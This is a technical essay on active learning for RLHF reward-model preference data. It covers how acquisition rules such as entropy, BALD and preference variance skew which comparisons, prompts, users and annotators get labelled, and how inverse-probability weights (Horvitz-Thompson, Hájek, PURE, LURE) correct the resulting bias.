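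Asking people about hard cases can reveal more about their values than asking about easy ones. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies what an observer can infer from someone's decisions. Nobody would quarantine a traveller who has a perfectly accurate negative test, so that decision reveals nothing about how a person weighs public health against freedom of movement. A decision about a traveller with some symptoms and no test does. In the paper's model, a person acts whenever the probability of illness passes their personal threshold. The number of decisions needed to locate that threshold is inversely proportional to the density of cases around it, and if every case is clear-cut, no amount of data is enough.

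In this model, however, the decision-maker is uncertain only about facts. The decision-maker doesn't know whether the traveller is ill, but has a fixed view of how bad each mistake would be. A near-tie in preference data may instead mean that people disagree about what is good, or that one person can't decide.

### Ignorance and disagreement

The entropy and margin rules can't tell ignorance from disagreement, which is the distinction BALD tries to draw. If the scores predicted by its plausible reward models scatter around the average in a roughly normal way, BALD's value for a comparison is approximately

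$$\tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,v,$$

where $v$ is the variance of the predicted score difference across those models. D-optimal design ranks single comparisons in the same order, since its gain is $\log(1+p(1-p)v)$. The table applies the rules to four made-up comparisons.

| Comparison | Predicted win rate | Variance $v$ | Entropy (bits) | BALD (approximate) | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split, many labels | 50% | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.0013 | 0 |
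| Even prediction, few labels | 50% | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.0250 | 0 |
| Clear favourite, few labels | 90% | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.0090 | 2.2 |
| Clear favourite, many labels | 90% | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.0005 | 2.2 |

The entropy rule gives both 50% comparisons the top score, so it will keep requesting labels on questions where people are already known to be divided. BALD rates the little-known 50% comparison twenty times as high as the well-known one, but also almost three times as high as the 90% comparison with the same variance. Near-ties are therefore over-represented even when BALD works as intended. Unlike the entropy rule, though, BALD stops favoring them once the model has established that they are ties.

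This matters in practice because labellers often disagree. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) puts typical agreement between labellers at 60% to 75%. Two labellers judging independently would agree that often if every comparison split labellers somewhere between 72:28 and 85:15. Much of the entropy in such data therefore comes from disagreement between labellers.

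BALD also needs a good estimate of $v$, which is hard to get for large language models. When Melo and colleagues tried BALD on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, it did no better than random selection, and larger base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters didn't help. They blame biased approximations to the Bayesian posterior and the use of a rule designed for one label at a time to choose whole batches. If the plausible models' predictions differ for one pair of summaries of a post, they probably differ for other pairs from the same post, so all of those pairs score highly. Only about 70% of the prompts in a BALD batch were distinct, and the first batch included some posts more than ten times.

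Melo and colleagues' method adds a bonus for prompts in thinly covered parts of the language model's feature space. With this bonus, almost every batch consisted entirely of distinct prompts. The method needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to reach the same performance on Reddit posts, and 68% fewer on news articles. However, the bonus introduces its own skew by favouring unusual prompts over typical ones. Melo and colleagues warn that it could even favour nonsensical prompts if these are scattered across the feature space.

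Uncertainty estimates may improve if reward models are built from models already tuned for reward modelling. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), most earlier work started from generic pretrained models and could have benefited from this change. It would help with the estimate of $v$, but BALD would still tend to select near-ties.

Text classification provides some direct evidence that a selection rule can favour items on which annotators disagree. In *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024) trained TinyBERT, a very small language model, to recognise moral content in tweets. When an uncertainty rule picked the tweets, the model's average score per annotator fell at the start of training. They attribute this to the rule repeatedly requesting labels for tweets it had already selected, to lower their entropy, even though the annotators'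 disagreement about them was irreconcilable.

### Rules that look for clear winners

Rules that favor large quality gaps skew the labels in the opposite direction. They would select the 90% comparisons in the table above. If they ranked everyday and contested prompts in one list, they would select the everyday ones first, because the score gap is 1.39 for those and 0.85 for contested prompts. Shen and colleagues plotted the comparisons that several rules select on a toy problem with a known two-dimensional reward. The entropy rule paired points of nearly equal reward, while the rule favoring large gaps paired a few extreme points with many others.

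DRTS and DeltaUCB, the two gap-seeking rules that did well in fine-tuning, choose one pair for each prompt, so they don't change the mix of prompts. But the two answers in each pair differ greatly in quality, so the reward model gets many labels showing that good answers beat bad ones and few showing which of two good answers people prefer.

Selection by preference variance applies the same idea to whole prompts. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, sample several responses to a prompt, predict the win probability for every pair with an existing reward model, and calculate the variance of those probabilities. Every pair counts in both orders, so the average probability is exactly one half. It follows that

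$$\text{PVar}(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[(p-\tfrac12)^2\big]=\tfrac14-\mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\big].$$

Preference variance is thus a quarter minus the average of $p(1-p)$, the factor in the Fisher information. Ranking prompts by preference variance therefore reverses the order given by $p(1-p)$ alone. A pair that splits 80:20 contributes 0.09, a 70:30 pair contributes 0.04 and an even split contributes nothing.

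Guo and colleagues illustrate low variance with the prompt "Are you an AI assistant?", which gets nearly the same answer every time. Their high-variance example is a request for help hacking a computer, where responses range from compliance to refusal. Dropping the first kind of prompt does little harm. But a moral question whose responses take very different positions can also have low variance, if the reward model has correctly learned that each position appeals to about half of people. The measure doesn't distinguish this prompt from the trivial one.

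The argument for the rule is about DPO rather than reward-model training. Guo and colleagues prove that the size of the DPO gradient on a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of its preference variance. Prompts with low variance therefore produce small updates, but the bound doesn't show that high-variance prompts produce large ones. Roughly, if the model rates two responses equally and people are evenly split between them, the updates from the two possible labels cancel on average. Those labels can still help train a reward model, which needs to learn to score the two responses equally.

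They trained Llama-3.1-8B on half of the prompts from each of two datasets and measured its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark.

| Prompts used for training | UltraFeedback | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-variance half | 36.2% | 36.2% |
| Random half | 34.9% | 33.6% |
| Lowest-variance half | 34.8% | 32.9% |

In a separate test with UltraFeedback's original labels, training on the top 10% of prompts gave a final win rate of 37.0%, compared with a peak of 36.5% from training on all prompts. These gains are modest, and an average win rate doesn't show what happened on contested prompts. Guo and colleagues also didn't test whether the selected prompts train a better reward model.

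### Moral judgments

Moral dilemmas are the sort of comparison that D-optimal design and the entropy rule pick, because the options are often close and differ in several ways that matter. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how consistently people answer such questions. In three to five sessions, the 404 participants in the analysis chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, including child dependants, years of life gained, drinking and past violent crimes.

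Six of the comparisons were repeated twice in every session. On average, participants changed their answers to these 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and clearly less consistent when the features conflicted. Consistency also fell as the two patients' predicted scores got closer.

Keswani and colleagues did not choose these questions by active learning, but it is a small step to infer from their results that selecting near-ties means collecting the judgments people are least likely to repeat. Some people may change their answers because they have thought more about the moral question, and others because they are tired or inattentive. A single label isn't enough to distinguish these causes.

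*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) simulated active learning under such conditions. The study created artificial decision-makers, most of whom scored each option by a weighted sum of its features. It then trained a linear model to predict one decision-maker's preferences from 5 to 50 comparisons, chosen at random, by BALD or by a margin rule.

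| Simulated preferences | Where active selection helped | Where it tied with random questions or lost |
|---|---|---|
| Change once, partway through | BALD often recovered quickly with five features | Often with ten features, when the change came after 20 or 30 answers |
| Too complex for the linear model | Few interactions relative to the number of features | Decision trees over few features |
| Noise added to each answer | BALD, even with a lot of noise | The margin rule, with a lot of noise |
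| Feature weights vary between answers | Only when the variation was small | At almost every other level of variation |

Changing preferences are a problem for active selection because it chooses each question based on earlier answers, including those given before the change. Random selection doesn't use earlier answers. Keswani and colleagues suggest discarding early answers or giving them less weight, but this requires knowing beforehand that someone's preferences are likely to settle only after some practice.

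The two kinds of noise give such different results because noise added to each answer mostly affects close choices, which is roughly what the Bradley-Terry model already assumes. If the weights themselves vary, however, there is no single set of weights behind the answers, so questions chosen to estimate one lose their advantage.

Weights can vary from label to label even if each annotator's own weights are stable. This happens when a developer sends each comparison to a randomly chosen annotator and annotators weigh the features differently. The simulations covered single decision-makers with at most 15 features, so they don't show how large the effect would be for a neural reward model. But they suggest that active selection helps least on moral questions where annotators' values differ most.

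### Users

A rule over-represents a group of users if that group's prompts tend to score higher than everyone else's. Phillips, Chang and Friedler (2017), in *Interpretable Active Learning*, proposed a way to measure this for rules based on uncertainty. They call a prediction certain if the model's confidence is at or above the median for the pool, and define the uncertainty bias of a group as

$$1-\frac{P(\text{certain}\mid\text{item from the group})}{P(\text{certain}\mid\text{item from everyone else})}.$$

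An uncertainty bias of zero means the model is equally certain about a group's prompts and everyone else's. Suppose a group writes a third of the prompts, and the model is certain about 30% of theirs and 60% of other people's. The uncertainty bias is then 0.5. If the developer labels the less certain half of the pool, 47% of the labeled prompts come from the group.

Phillips and colleagues applied the measure to records of 6,172 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. They used a logistic regression, first trained on 400 randomly chosen records, to predict who would be arrested again. Uncertainty sampling removed most of the difference in certainty between predictions for white and Hispanic people. Predictions for Black people stayed considerably less certain even after 2,000 more labels, although they were the largest group in the data. One possible reason is that the recorded features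 predicted re-arrest less well for them, in which case extra labels couldn't remove the difference.

The starting set also had a lasting influence. Across 150 random starting sets, groups that began with more uncertainty bias tended to have more of it after 1,500 further labels. The initial value explained only 12% to 26% of the variation within each group, though Phillips and colleagues call the effect strong. These results come from an older kind of model that predicted an event instead of a preference. Developers could calculate the same measure for a reward model if they know which group wrote each prompt.

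There is less evidence about language-model users. Melo and colleagues measured how selection changes the mix of prompts, but not which users the prompts came from. Melikidze and colleagues acknowledge that their active pipeline may amplify biases in prompts, annotators or judges. A limited literature search found no audit of how active prompt selection shifts a language model's reward across user groups. Auditors could train one reward model on a random sample and another on an actively selected sample from the same pool, then compare how well each predicts different groups' choices.

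### Annotators

Developers have more control over annotators because they can decide whom to ask. Van der Meer and colleagues tested ways of choosing annotators on DICES, a set of 990 chatbot conversations that 172 people had rated for safety. In ordinary active learning, they picked a conversation and collected every available rating of it. In their annotator-centric version, they picked a conversation and then a single annotator. One strategy was to choose the person whose previously rated conversations were least like the new one, and another was to choose the person whose rating history was least like other annotators'.

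The table compares results on DICES when an uncertainty rule picked the conversations with results from training on all the data. F1 measures classification accuracy, so higher is better. The divergence measures how far the predicted ratings are from an annotator's actual ratings, so lower is better. The worst-off annotators are the 10% for whom the model performed worst.

| Ratings used for training | F1 against majority rating | F1, worst-off annotators | Divergence, worst-off annotators |
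|---|---|---|---|
| All ratings of all conversations | 59.0 | 12.3 | 0.479 |
| All ratings of selected conversations | 46.2 | 11.7 | 0.427 |
| One random annotator at a time | 53.2 | 16.7 | 0.453 |
| Annotator with least similar conversations | 63.1 | 18.4 | 0.447 |
| Annotator least like the others | 58.9 | 16.9 | 0.370 |

Choosing annotators deliberately represented minority opinions better, but how much better depended on the measure. On F1, most of the improvement for the worst-off annotators came from asking one person at a time, even when that person was chosen at random. On divergence, picking the annotator least like the others clearly helped. However, that strategy fitted the overall distribution of ratings worse, with a divergence of 0.142 compared with 0.100 for random annotators.

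The method also overshot on disagreement. Late in training, only 17% of the conversations had about the right amount of disagreement among their collected ratings, compared with 64% under random choice. So a strategy that protects minority opinions can over-represent them relative to the annotator pool. The method also needs many annotators per item. DICES has about 73 ratings per conversation, but on two other datasets, with three or four labels per item, the method had little or no advantage over ordinary active learning.

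Choosing annotators for their informativeness may have the opposite effect. In the reliability model that Liu and colleagues describe, a label from annotator $j$, whose reliability is $\beta_j$, carries information $\beta_j^2\,p(1-p)$ about the shared score difference. On a near-tie, an annotator with a reliability of 1 therefore gives about four times as much information per label as one with a reliability of 0.5.

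But the model uses a single reliability estimate for everything that makes a person's choices depart from the shared scores, so carelessness and unusual values both lower it. An annotator who thinks carefully but often disagrees with the majority would get a low estimate and then fewer questions. This prediction comes from the formula, not from an experiment, but a developer can check it by comparing how many questions go to annotators who often dissent and how many go to the rest.

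## Inclusion probabilities and inverse weighting

Survey statisticians often deliberately sample some groups more heavily than others and still get accurate averages for the whole population. They do this by weighting each sampled item by one over its inclusion probability, the chance that the selection procedure picks it. A person with a 1 in 18 chance of selection therefore counts as 18 people. *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (Zhao, 2026) traces the idea to a 1943 paper by Hansen and Hurwitz. Horvitz and Thompson turned it into a general formula in 1952.

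### Dividing by the chance of selection

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 comparisons in the same mix as before, 900 everyday and 100 contested, and the developer labels a random 50 of each. The direct answer wins 40 of the labelled everyday comparisons and 15 of the contested ones, which is 55% of the labelled set, although the true figure for the pool is 75%. Each everyday comparison had a 50 in 900 chance of selection, so its weight is 18. Each contested one had a 50 in 100 chance, so its weight is 2. The weighted wins come to $40\times18+15\times2=750$ out of 1,000, which matches the true 75%.

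In general, let $y_i$ be the answer for item $i$ (here 1 if the direct answer wins and 0 otherwise), $\pi_i$ its inclusion probability, $N$ the size of the pool and $S$ the set of labelled items. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator of the pool average is

$$\hat\mu_{HT}=\frac1N\sum_{i\in S}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

The proof that it is unbiased takes one line. Let $I_i$ be 1 if item $i$ ends up in $S$ and 0 otherwise. The expected value of $I_i$ is $\pi_i$, so

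$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu_{HT}]=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}[I_i]\,\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i.$$

The proof treats only the selection as random and assumes nothing about the answers. Unlike the argument that selection is harmless, it doesn't require a correctly specified model. Every item in the pool must have a positive inclusion probability, and the developer must know that probability for every item in the sample. When all items have the same inclusion probability $n/N$, the formula reduces to the ordinary average, as Ghojogh, Ghojogh and colleagues (2020) show in their tutorial *Sampling Algorithms, from Survey Sampling to Monte Carlo Methods*.

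The estimator can be erratic when the size of the sample is left to chance. Suppose the developer flips a separate coin for each comparison, with the same probabilities, and happens to label 60 everyday comparisons instead of 50. The direct answer wins 48 of them. The weighted wins are now $48\times18+15\times2=894$, for an estimate of 89%. The trouble is that the weights add up to 1,180, while the pool has only 1,000 items. The Hájek estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$:

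$$\hat\mu_{H}=\frac{\sum_{i\in S}y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_{i\in S}1/\pi_i}.$$

This gives $894/1180$, or 76%. *Worth Weighting?* (2017) notes that the Horvitz-Thompson estimate varies in this way even if every answer is the same. The Hájek estimate has a small bias, though it could be large if the weights and the answers are strongly related. When the selections are independent, the bias shrinks in inverse proportion to the expected sample size. The Hájek estimate usually has the smaller variance, though Zhao notes that this isn't guaranteed. In the first sample above, the weights sum to exactly 1,000, so the two estimates are equal.

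### Weighting the reward-model loss

The survey answer can be any number attached to an item, including a training loss. Clémençon, Bertail and Papa (2019), in *Learning from Survey Training Samples*, make this substitution for classifiers. For a reward function $r$, let $\ell_i(r)$ be the Bradley-Terry loss on comparison $i$. The weighted loss is

$$\hat L_{HT}(r)=\frac1N\sum_{i\in S}\frac{\ell_i(r)}{\pi_i},$$

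and for any fixed $r$ it is an unbiased estimate of the average loss over the pool. Training then looks for the $r$ that makes it smallest. The one-weight model from the earlier example matches the weighted win rate of 75%, so it learns a weight of 1.10 from the half-and-half sample, just as it would from a random one. Without the weights it learned 0.20. The choice between Horvitz-Thompson and Hájek doesn't affect which reward function wins, because the sum of the weights is the same for every candidate. It only changes the scale of the loss relative to any regularisation penalty.

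Weighting also corrects the distortion when the reward model's input includes only an unreliable flag for contested prompts. In that example, someone who knew the true types labelled equal numbers of each, and the learned weight for flagged prompts changed sign. About 10 of the 50 everyday comparisons and 40 of the 50 contested ones are flagged. With weights of 18 for each everyday comparison and 2 for each contested one, they count as 180 and 80, so 31% of the flagged total is contested, as in the pool, and the learned weight returns to 0.60. The developer needs only the probability with which the selector chose each item, and the true type does not have to be an input to the reward model.

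Clémençon and colleagues prove a guarantee for the classifier that minimises the weighted error. The excess error is at most of order $\sqrt{\kappa\log N/n}$, where

$$\kappa=\frac{n/N}{\min_i\pi_i}.$$

For simple random sampling, $\kappa$ is 1. For the half-and-half sample, it is $0.1\times18=1.8$, so 100 labels give about the same guarantee as 56 randomly sampled ones. The item least likely to be selected determines $\kappa$, regardless of the other items' inclusion probabilities. The proof covers misclassification error under fixed-size sampling schemes, and the paper describes extending it to losses such as logistic loss as straightforward.

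Weighting can also estimate results for a target distribution other than the pool. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the general form, in which each item's weight is its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the distribution that produced the data. If contested prompts make up 20% of deployment traffic instead of 10%, the developer multiplies their weight by 2 and the everyday weight by 8/9. The weights become 4 for contested prompts and 16 for everyday ones, and the direct answer's estimated win rate for that target is $(40\times16+15\times4)/1000$, or 70%.

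### Why active selection is harder than a survey

A pollster fixes every inclusion probability before the first interview, but an acquisition rule recalculates its scores after each batch of labels. An item's overall chance of selection therefore depends on labels that annotators could have given but didn't. If the first annotator had preferred the other response, the rule might have selected different comparisons afterwards. To calculate $\pi_i$ exactly, the developer would have to add up the probabilities of all possible sequences of items and labels that include item $i$. The developer can know the probability of each draw given the earlier draws and labels, and the corrections for active learning use only these conditional probabilities.

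The second difficulty is that developers rarely pay for the same label twice, so each labelled item leaves the pool. *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019) warns in a footnote that the probability of a draw is then not proportional to the inclusion probability. Suppose a pool has four comparisons, A to D, with first-draw probabilities of 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%. After each draw, the developer removes the chosen comparison and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%. Over two draws, A is labelled 83% of the time and C 25%. A is five times as likely as C to be drawn first, but only about three times as likely to be in the sample. If the developer draws all four, every inclusion probability is 100%.

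### Coin flips in a stream

Both difficulties disappear if items arrive one at a time and the developer decides on each of them once. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, built a method for this setting:

1. Receive the next unlabelled item.
2. Use the labels collected so far to choose a probability $p_t$ for it.
3. Flip a coin that lands heads with probability $p_t$. On heads, buy the label and store it with weight $1/p_t$. On tails, move on.
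4. Refit the model to the weighted labels.

After $T$ items, the estimated loss of a model $r$ is

$$L_T(r)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{Q_t}{p_t}\,\ell_t(r),$$

where $Q_t$ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The learner fixes $p_t$ before it flips the coin, so the one-line proof applies to each term given the past. $T$ counts every item that arrived, including those without a label.

Their first theorem shows that if $p_t$ never falls below a fixed floor, the estimated losses converge to the true ones for any data distribution and any finite class of models. Training therefore converges to the best model in the class even if none of them is correct, which is the case where unweighted active learning fails. The worst-case bound is loose, however. With a floor of 0.1, it allows up to 200 times as many labels as ordinary supervised learning.

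A better rule sets $p_t$ by disagreement between models. The learner keeps every model whose weighted loss is close to the best, and $p_t$ is the largest difference in loss between any two of them on the new item, over both possible labels. The method covers the logistic loss, so it suits Bradley-Terry models. Suppose score differences are limited to between −3 and 3. The largest possible loss is then 3.05, and the learner divides all losses by 3.05 to keep them between 0 and 1. If one of the kept models gives the first response a 90% chance of winning and another gives it 50%, their losses differ most when the first response loses, by $\ln(0.5/0.1)=1.61$. Then $p_t=0.53$, and a label would get a weight of 1.9. If the kept models' estimates range only from 70% to 75%, $p_t$ is 0.06 and the weight is 17.

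This version needs no floor under $p_t$. When the surviving models would all have the same loss as each other whichever response wins, $p_t$ is zero, and skipping the item does no harm because its label couldn't help choose between them. But the guarantee depends on tracking every surviving model, which nobody can do for a neural network. A developer can use an ensemble instead of the full set, but should then keep a floor under $p_t$ because the ensemble's members may agree and all be wrong.

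### PURE and LURE for pools

Reward-model developers usually choose from a pool. Let $q_m$ be the probability with which the rule drew its $m$-th item, given everything before that draw. The obvious weight is $1/(Nq_m)$. But the $m$-th draw can only reach items that are still unlabelled, so this weight gives an estimate that leaves out the losses on the items already labelled. Farquhar and colleagues add them back:

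$$a_m=\frac{\ell_{i_m}}{Nq_m}+\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{m-1}\ell_{i_t}.$$

In the average over possible $m$-th draws, each remaining item's loss is multiplied by its draw probability and divided by $N$ times that same probability. The probabilities cancel, so the first term averages to the remaining items' share of the pool loss, and the second term adds the rest. The expected value of $a_m$ is therefore the pool average, regardless of which items were drawn earlier or how their labels affected the selection rule.

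The plain unbiased risk estimator, PURE, is the mean of $a_1,\dots,a_M$ for $M$ labels. Collecting the terms gives item $m$ a weight of

$$\frac{1}{Nq_m}+\frac{M-m}{N}.$$

PURE has an odd property. Even if the rule draws uniformly, earlier items count for more than later ones. With a pool of four and two uniform draws, the weights are 1.25 and 0.75, although both items had the same chance. The levelled unbiased risk estimator, LURE, removes this by giving the later $a_m$ more influence, so that the expected weight is 1 at every position. Its estimate is $\frac1M\sum_m v_m\ell_{i_m}$, with

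$$v_m=1+\left(\frac{u_m}{q_m}-1\right)\frac{N-M}{N-m},$$

where $u_m=1/(N-m+1)$ is the probability with which a uniform rule would pick each of the $N-m+1$ items that remain at the $m$-th draw. The fraction inside the brackets is that uniform probability divided by the actual one. An item that the rule favoured gets a weight below 1, and an item it picked against the odds gets a weight above 1. The last factor pulls the weights towards 1 as the labelled share of the pool grows. Once the developer has labelled everything, all weights are 1.

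In the pool of four comparisons, suppose the rule draws A first, with probability 0.5, and then C. After A leaves, C's probability is $0.1/0.5=0.2$. The LURE weights are

$$v_1=1+\left(\tfrac{1/4}{0.5}-1\right)\tfrac23=0.67,\qquad v_2=1+\left(\tfrac{1/3}{0.2}-1\right)\tfrac22=1.67.$$

Let the reward model's losses on A, B, C and D be 1.2, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, so the pool average is 0.60. The table shows each method's estimate from this draw and its average estimate over all possible draws.

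| Method | Weight on A | Weight on C | Estimate from this draw | Average over all draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| $1/(Nq_m)$ only | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| PURE | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| LURE | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The unweighted average is too high because the rule is more likely to select comparisons with high losses. The simple weights overcorrect because they leave out A after the first draw. This error is small when the developer labels a tiny part of the pool, but in this pool of four it lowers the average estimate from 0.60 to 0.49.

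The LURE weights depend on $M$, so the developer has to recalculate all of them whenever new labels arrive. With a third label, A's weight would rise from 0.67 to 0.83. The weights average 1 only over many repetitions. In this draw they average 1.17, which the developer can correct by dividing each weight by their sum, as Hájek does. Farquhar and colleagues recommend LURE over PURE in every case, mainly for its lower variance. Both are unbiased for a reward function fixed independently of the labels, so neither removes overfitting.

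### Rules that always take the top scores

A rule that always takes the highest score gives the top item a draw probability of 1 and every other item 0. With $q_m=1$, the LURE weight simplifies to

$$v_m=\frac{M-m+1}{N-m+1},$$

which depends only on the order of the draws. The weights come out the same whether the rule chose contested prompts or everyday ones, so they can't correct the mix.

Farquhar and colleagues derive the bias for a set $I$ of items that the rule never considers. Both estimators then average

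$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell_n-\frac1N\sum_{n\in I}\ell_n,$$

as if the reward model had no loss at all on the missing items. If the rule in the small example could never pick C or D, the estimate would average 0.475 instead of 0.60. For a top-scoring rule the excluded set changes with every draw, and the bias remains. Training on such a loss puts no penalty on mistakes about the excluded items. If the entropy rule has labelled only contested prompts, there is no everyday label to give a large weight to.

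More labels do not always help. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (van Tulder and Loog, 2022) describes the missed cluster problem, a known failure of rules that select the items closest to a classifier's current boundary for labeling. If the data fall into several groups and the starting labels all come from the two in the middle, the rule keeps selecting items between those two. It never selects items from the outer groups, whose labels would show that the best boundary lies elsewhere.

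Some methods produce numbers that look like inclusion probabilities but aren't. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first gives each candidate comparison a "relaxed inclusion weight" between 0 and 1. It then rounds the largest weights up to 1 to get a fixed selection, and improves that selection by swapping comparisons in and out. A comparison with a weight of 0.4 that is left out had no chance of being selected, so dividing by 0.4 would correct nothing. To turn the weights into real inclusion probabilities, the developer would have to raise any that are zero and then draw comparisons at random according to the weights.

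### Making the rule random

The repair is to let the scores set the odds of selection. Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning*, compare three ways to do this. For an item with score $s_i$ and rank $r_i$, the draw probability is proportional to

- $e^{\beta s_i}$ for softmax selection,
- $s_i^{\beta}$ for power selection,
- $r_i^{-\beta}$ for soft-rank selection.

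At $\beta=0$ all three are uniform, and as $\beta$ grows they approach the top-scoring rule. Alongside softmax, Farquhar and colleagues suggest a fourth option, which draws uniformly with probability $\varepsilon$ and takes the top item otherwise. The table shows all four rules applied to the BALD scores of the four made-up comparisons from the previous section.

| Comparison | BALD score | Softmax, $\beta=100$ | Power, $\beta=1$ | Soft-rank, $\beta=1$ | Top item with 20% uniform |
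|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split, many labels | 0.0013 | 7% | 4% | 16% | 5% |
| Even prediction, few labels | 0.0250 | 72% | 70% | 48% | 85% |
| Clear favourite, few labels | 0.0090 | 15% | 25% | 24% | 5% |
| Clear favourite, many labels | 0.0005 | 6% | 1% | 12% | 5% |

Softmax selection depends on the units of the score. With $\beta=1$, it would give each of these comparisons a probability of about 25%, because the scores differ so little. Power selection doesn't depend on the units, and Kirsch and colleagues consider it the most sensible choice for BALD and entropy, where a score near zero means that a label would add almost no information. Soft-rank selection suits scores whose order is more reliable than their size.

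For softmax selection, a developer can draw a whole batch at once by adding independent Gumbel noise with scale $1/\beta$ to every score and taking the items with the highest totals. This is equivalent to drawing items one by one without replacement. Kool and colleagues give the exact probability of each draw, which is the item's softmax weight divided by the total weight of the items still in the pool. The 0.5 and 0.2 in the small example come from this formula and can be used directly in LURE.

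Randomness may even improve a batch. The top-scoring rule chooses every item using scores computed before the batch, although each new label changes the scores of the rest. In Kirsch and colleagues' experiments, mostly on image classification, random selection generally beat taking the top scores and was competitive with methods designed to build varied batches. Choosing 100 items from a pool of 10,000 took 0.2 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for one of those methods and about an hour and a half for another. The experiments did not include preference data, but BALD tends to fill a batch with comparisons from the same Reddit post, and random selection should reduce that kind of redundancy.

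Mixing a top-scoring rule with uniform draws is the easiest change, but most of the labels the rule chose then get very little weight. With a pool of 10,000 items, 1,000 labels drawn one at a time, and $\varepsilon=0.2$, about 800 labels go to top-scoring items, whose draw probability was at least 0.8. Their LURE weights average 0.05. The other 200 labels have weights averaging 4.8 and carry 96% of the total weight, so the corrected loss is close to what the developer would get from those 200 random labels alone. Mixing uniform draws with softmax or power selection avoids such extreme weights while still guaranteeing every item a minimum chance of being drawn.

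### What to record at selection time

A developer can't reconstruct draw probabilities from the labelled set, because they depend on the scores of all the items that the rule passed over. The record for each round should therefore include:

- the identity of every item in the pool, with any filtering or removal of duplicates that came before scoring;
- the order of the draws, and the probability of each chosen item at the moment of its draw;
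- the scores of the whole pool, the model version behind them, the values of $\beta$ and $\varepsilon$, and the random seed;
- every item that went to an annotator and came back without a label, or whose label the developer later removed.

The initial random labels belong in the same record. They count as uniform draws, so LURE can include them without a separate formula.

Without this record, a preference dataset resembles a survey of volunteers. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that such a sample has no known design weights, so statisticians have to construct weights by other means. Developers can sometimes partly recover the inclusion probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues observe that informativeness scores are often so noisy that a supposedly fixed rule already selects partly at random. A developer who kept the earlier labels and the pool could rerun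 the scoring with different seeds and count how often each item is selected. Items never selected in these reruns would still have an estimated probability of zero.

### What the weights can and can't repair

Inverse weighting works for reward models as it does for surveys when the developer selects from a known pool with known, positive probabilities. It restores the pool's proportions but not its detail. As van Tulder and Loog stress, some regions may still contain very few labels even when the weighted distribution is right. This matters when someone reuses the data to train a different reward model. If the new model depends on distinctions within everyday prompts, 50 heavily weighted labels from those prompts may teach it less than the 90 that a random sample of 100 would contain.

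Weighting cannot represent people or prompts missing from the pool. If the pool comes from the logs of an English-language product, the inclusion probability of a Swahili prompt is zero before the acquisition rule selects anything.

Inverse weighting can correct some selection that depends on the label, because the Horvitz-Thompson proof allows $\pi_i$ to depend on the answer as long as the developer knows $\pi_i$. For example, the earlier filter kept only a quarter of the labels that disagreed with the reward model. If it chose that quarter at random, giving the surviving disagreements a weight of 4 restores the true win rate. Weighting can't undo an agreement filter, because the filter keeps comparisons with split votes with probability zero. It also can't correct for annotators skipping unpleasant comparisons, because nobody knows the probability that they skip one.

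Weights also leave wrong labels wrong. Preference labels often come from AI judges, as *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) notes, and Du and colleagues work out how selection interacts with such a judge's errors. Let $\delta(z)$ be the judge's probability of preferring the first response in comparison $z$ minus the human probability, $X(z)$ the difference between the responses' features, and $\omega(z)$ how many times more common $z$ is in the selected data than in a reference distribution $\nu$. The errors push the learned reward away from human preferences by way of the average

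$$\mathbb{E}_\nu[\delta X]+\mathbb{E}_\nu\big[(\omega-1)\,\delta X\big].$$

The first term is present without any selection, and the second comes from selection alone.

Suppose 90% of the prompts in a pool are everyday and 10% are contested. People prefer the direct answer 80% of the time on everyday prompts and 30% of the time on contested ones, while a judge prefers it 82% and 12% of the time. The judge's errors cancel over the whole pool, so its win rate for the direct answer matches the human rate of 75%. In a sample split evenly between the two types, the judge's win rate is 47%, while the human rate is 55%. Inverse weights restore the pool's proportions and bring the judge's win rate back to 75%. But if the judge's rates were 90% and 40%, its win rate over the whole pool would be 85%, and the weighted estimate would also be 85% instead of the human 75%.

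Du and colleagues instead estimate the judge's errors together with the reward, using some human labels, and choose comparisons that help to tell the two apart. They tested this on Chatbot Arena data with 17 AI judges, measuring how far an assistant trained on the learned reward would be from one trained on a reward fitted to human preferences. With the same estimation method throughout, their selection rule cut this distance to about 40% of its value under random selection, D-optimal design cut it to half, and the entropy rule nearly tripled it. Correcting for judge bias therefore does not make every acquisition rule safe, although the experiment doesn't show how much of the increase under the entropy rule came from the judges' errors.

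## Weighting pairs of responses or models

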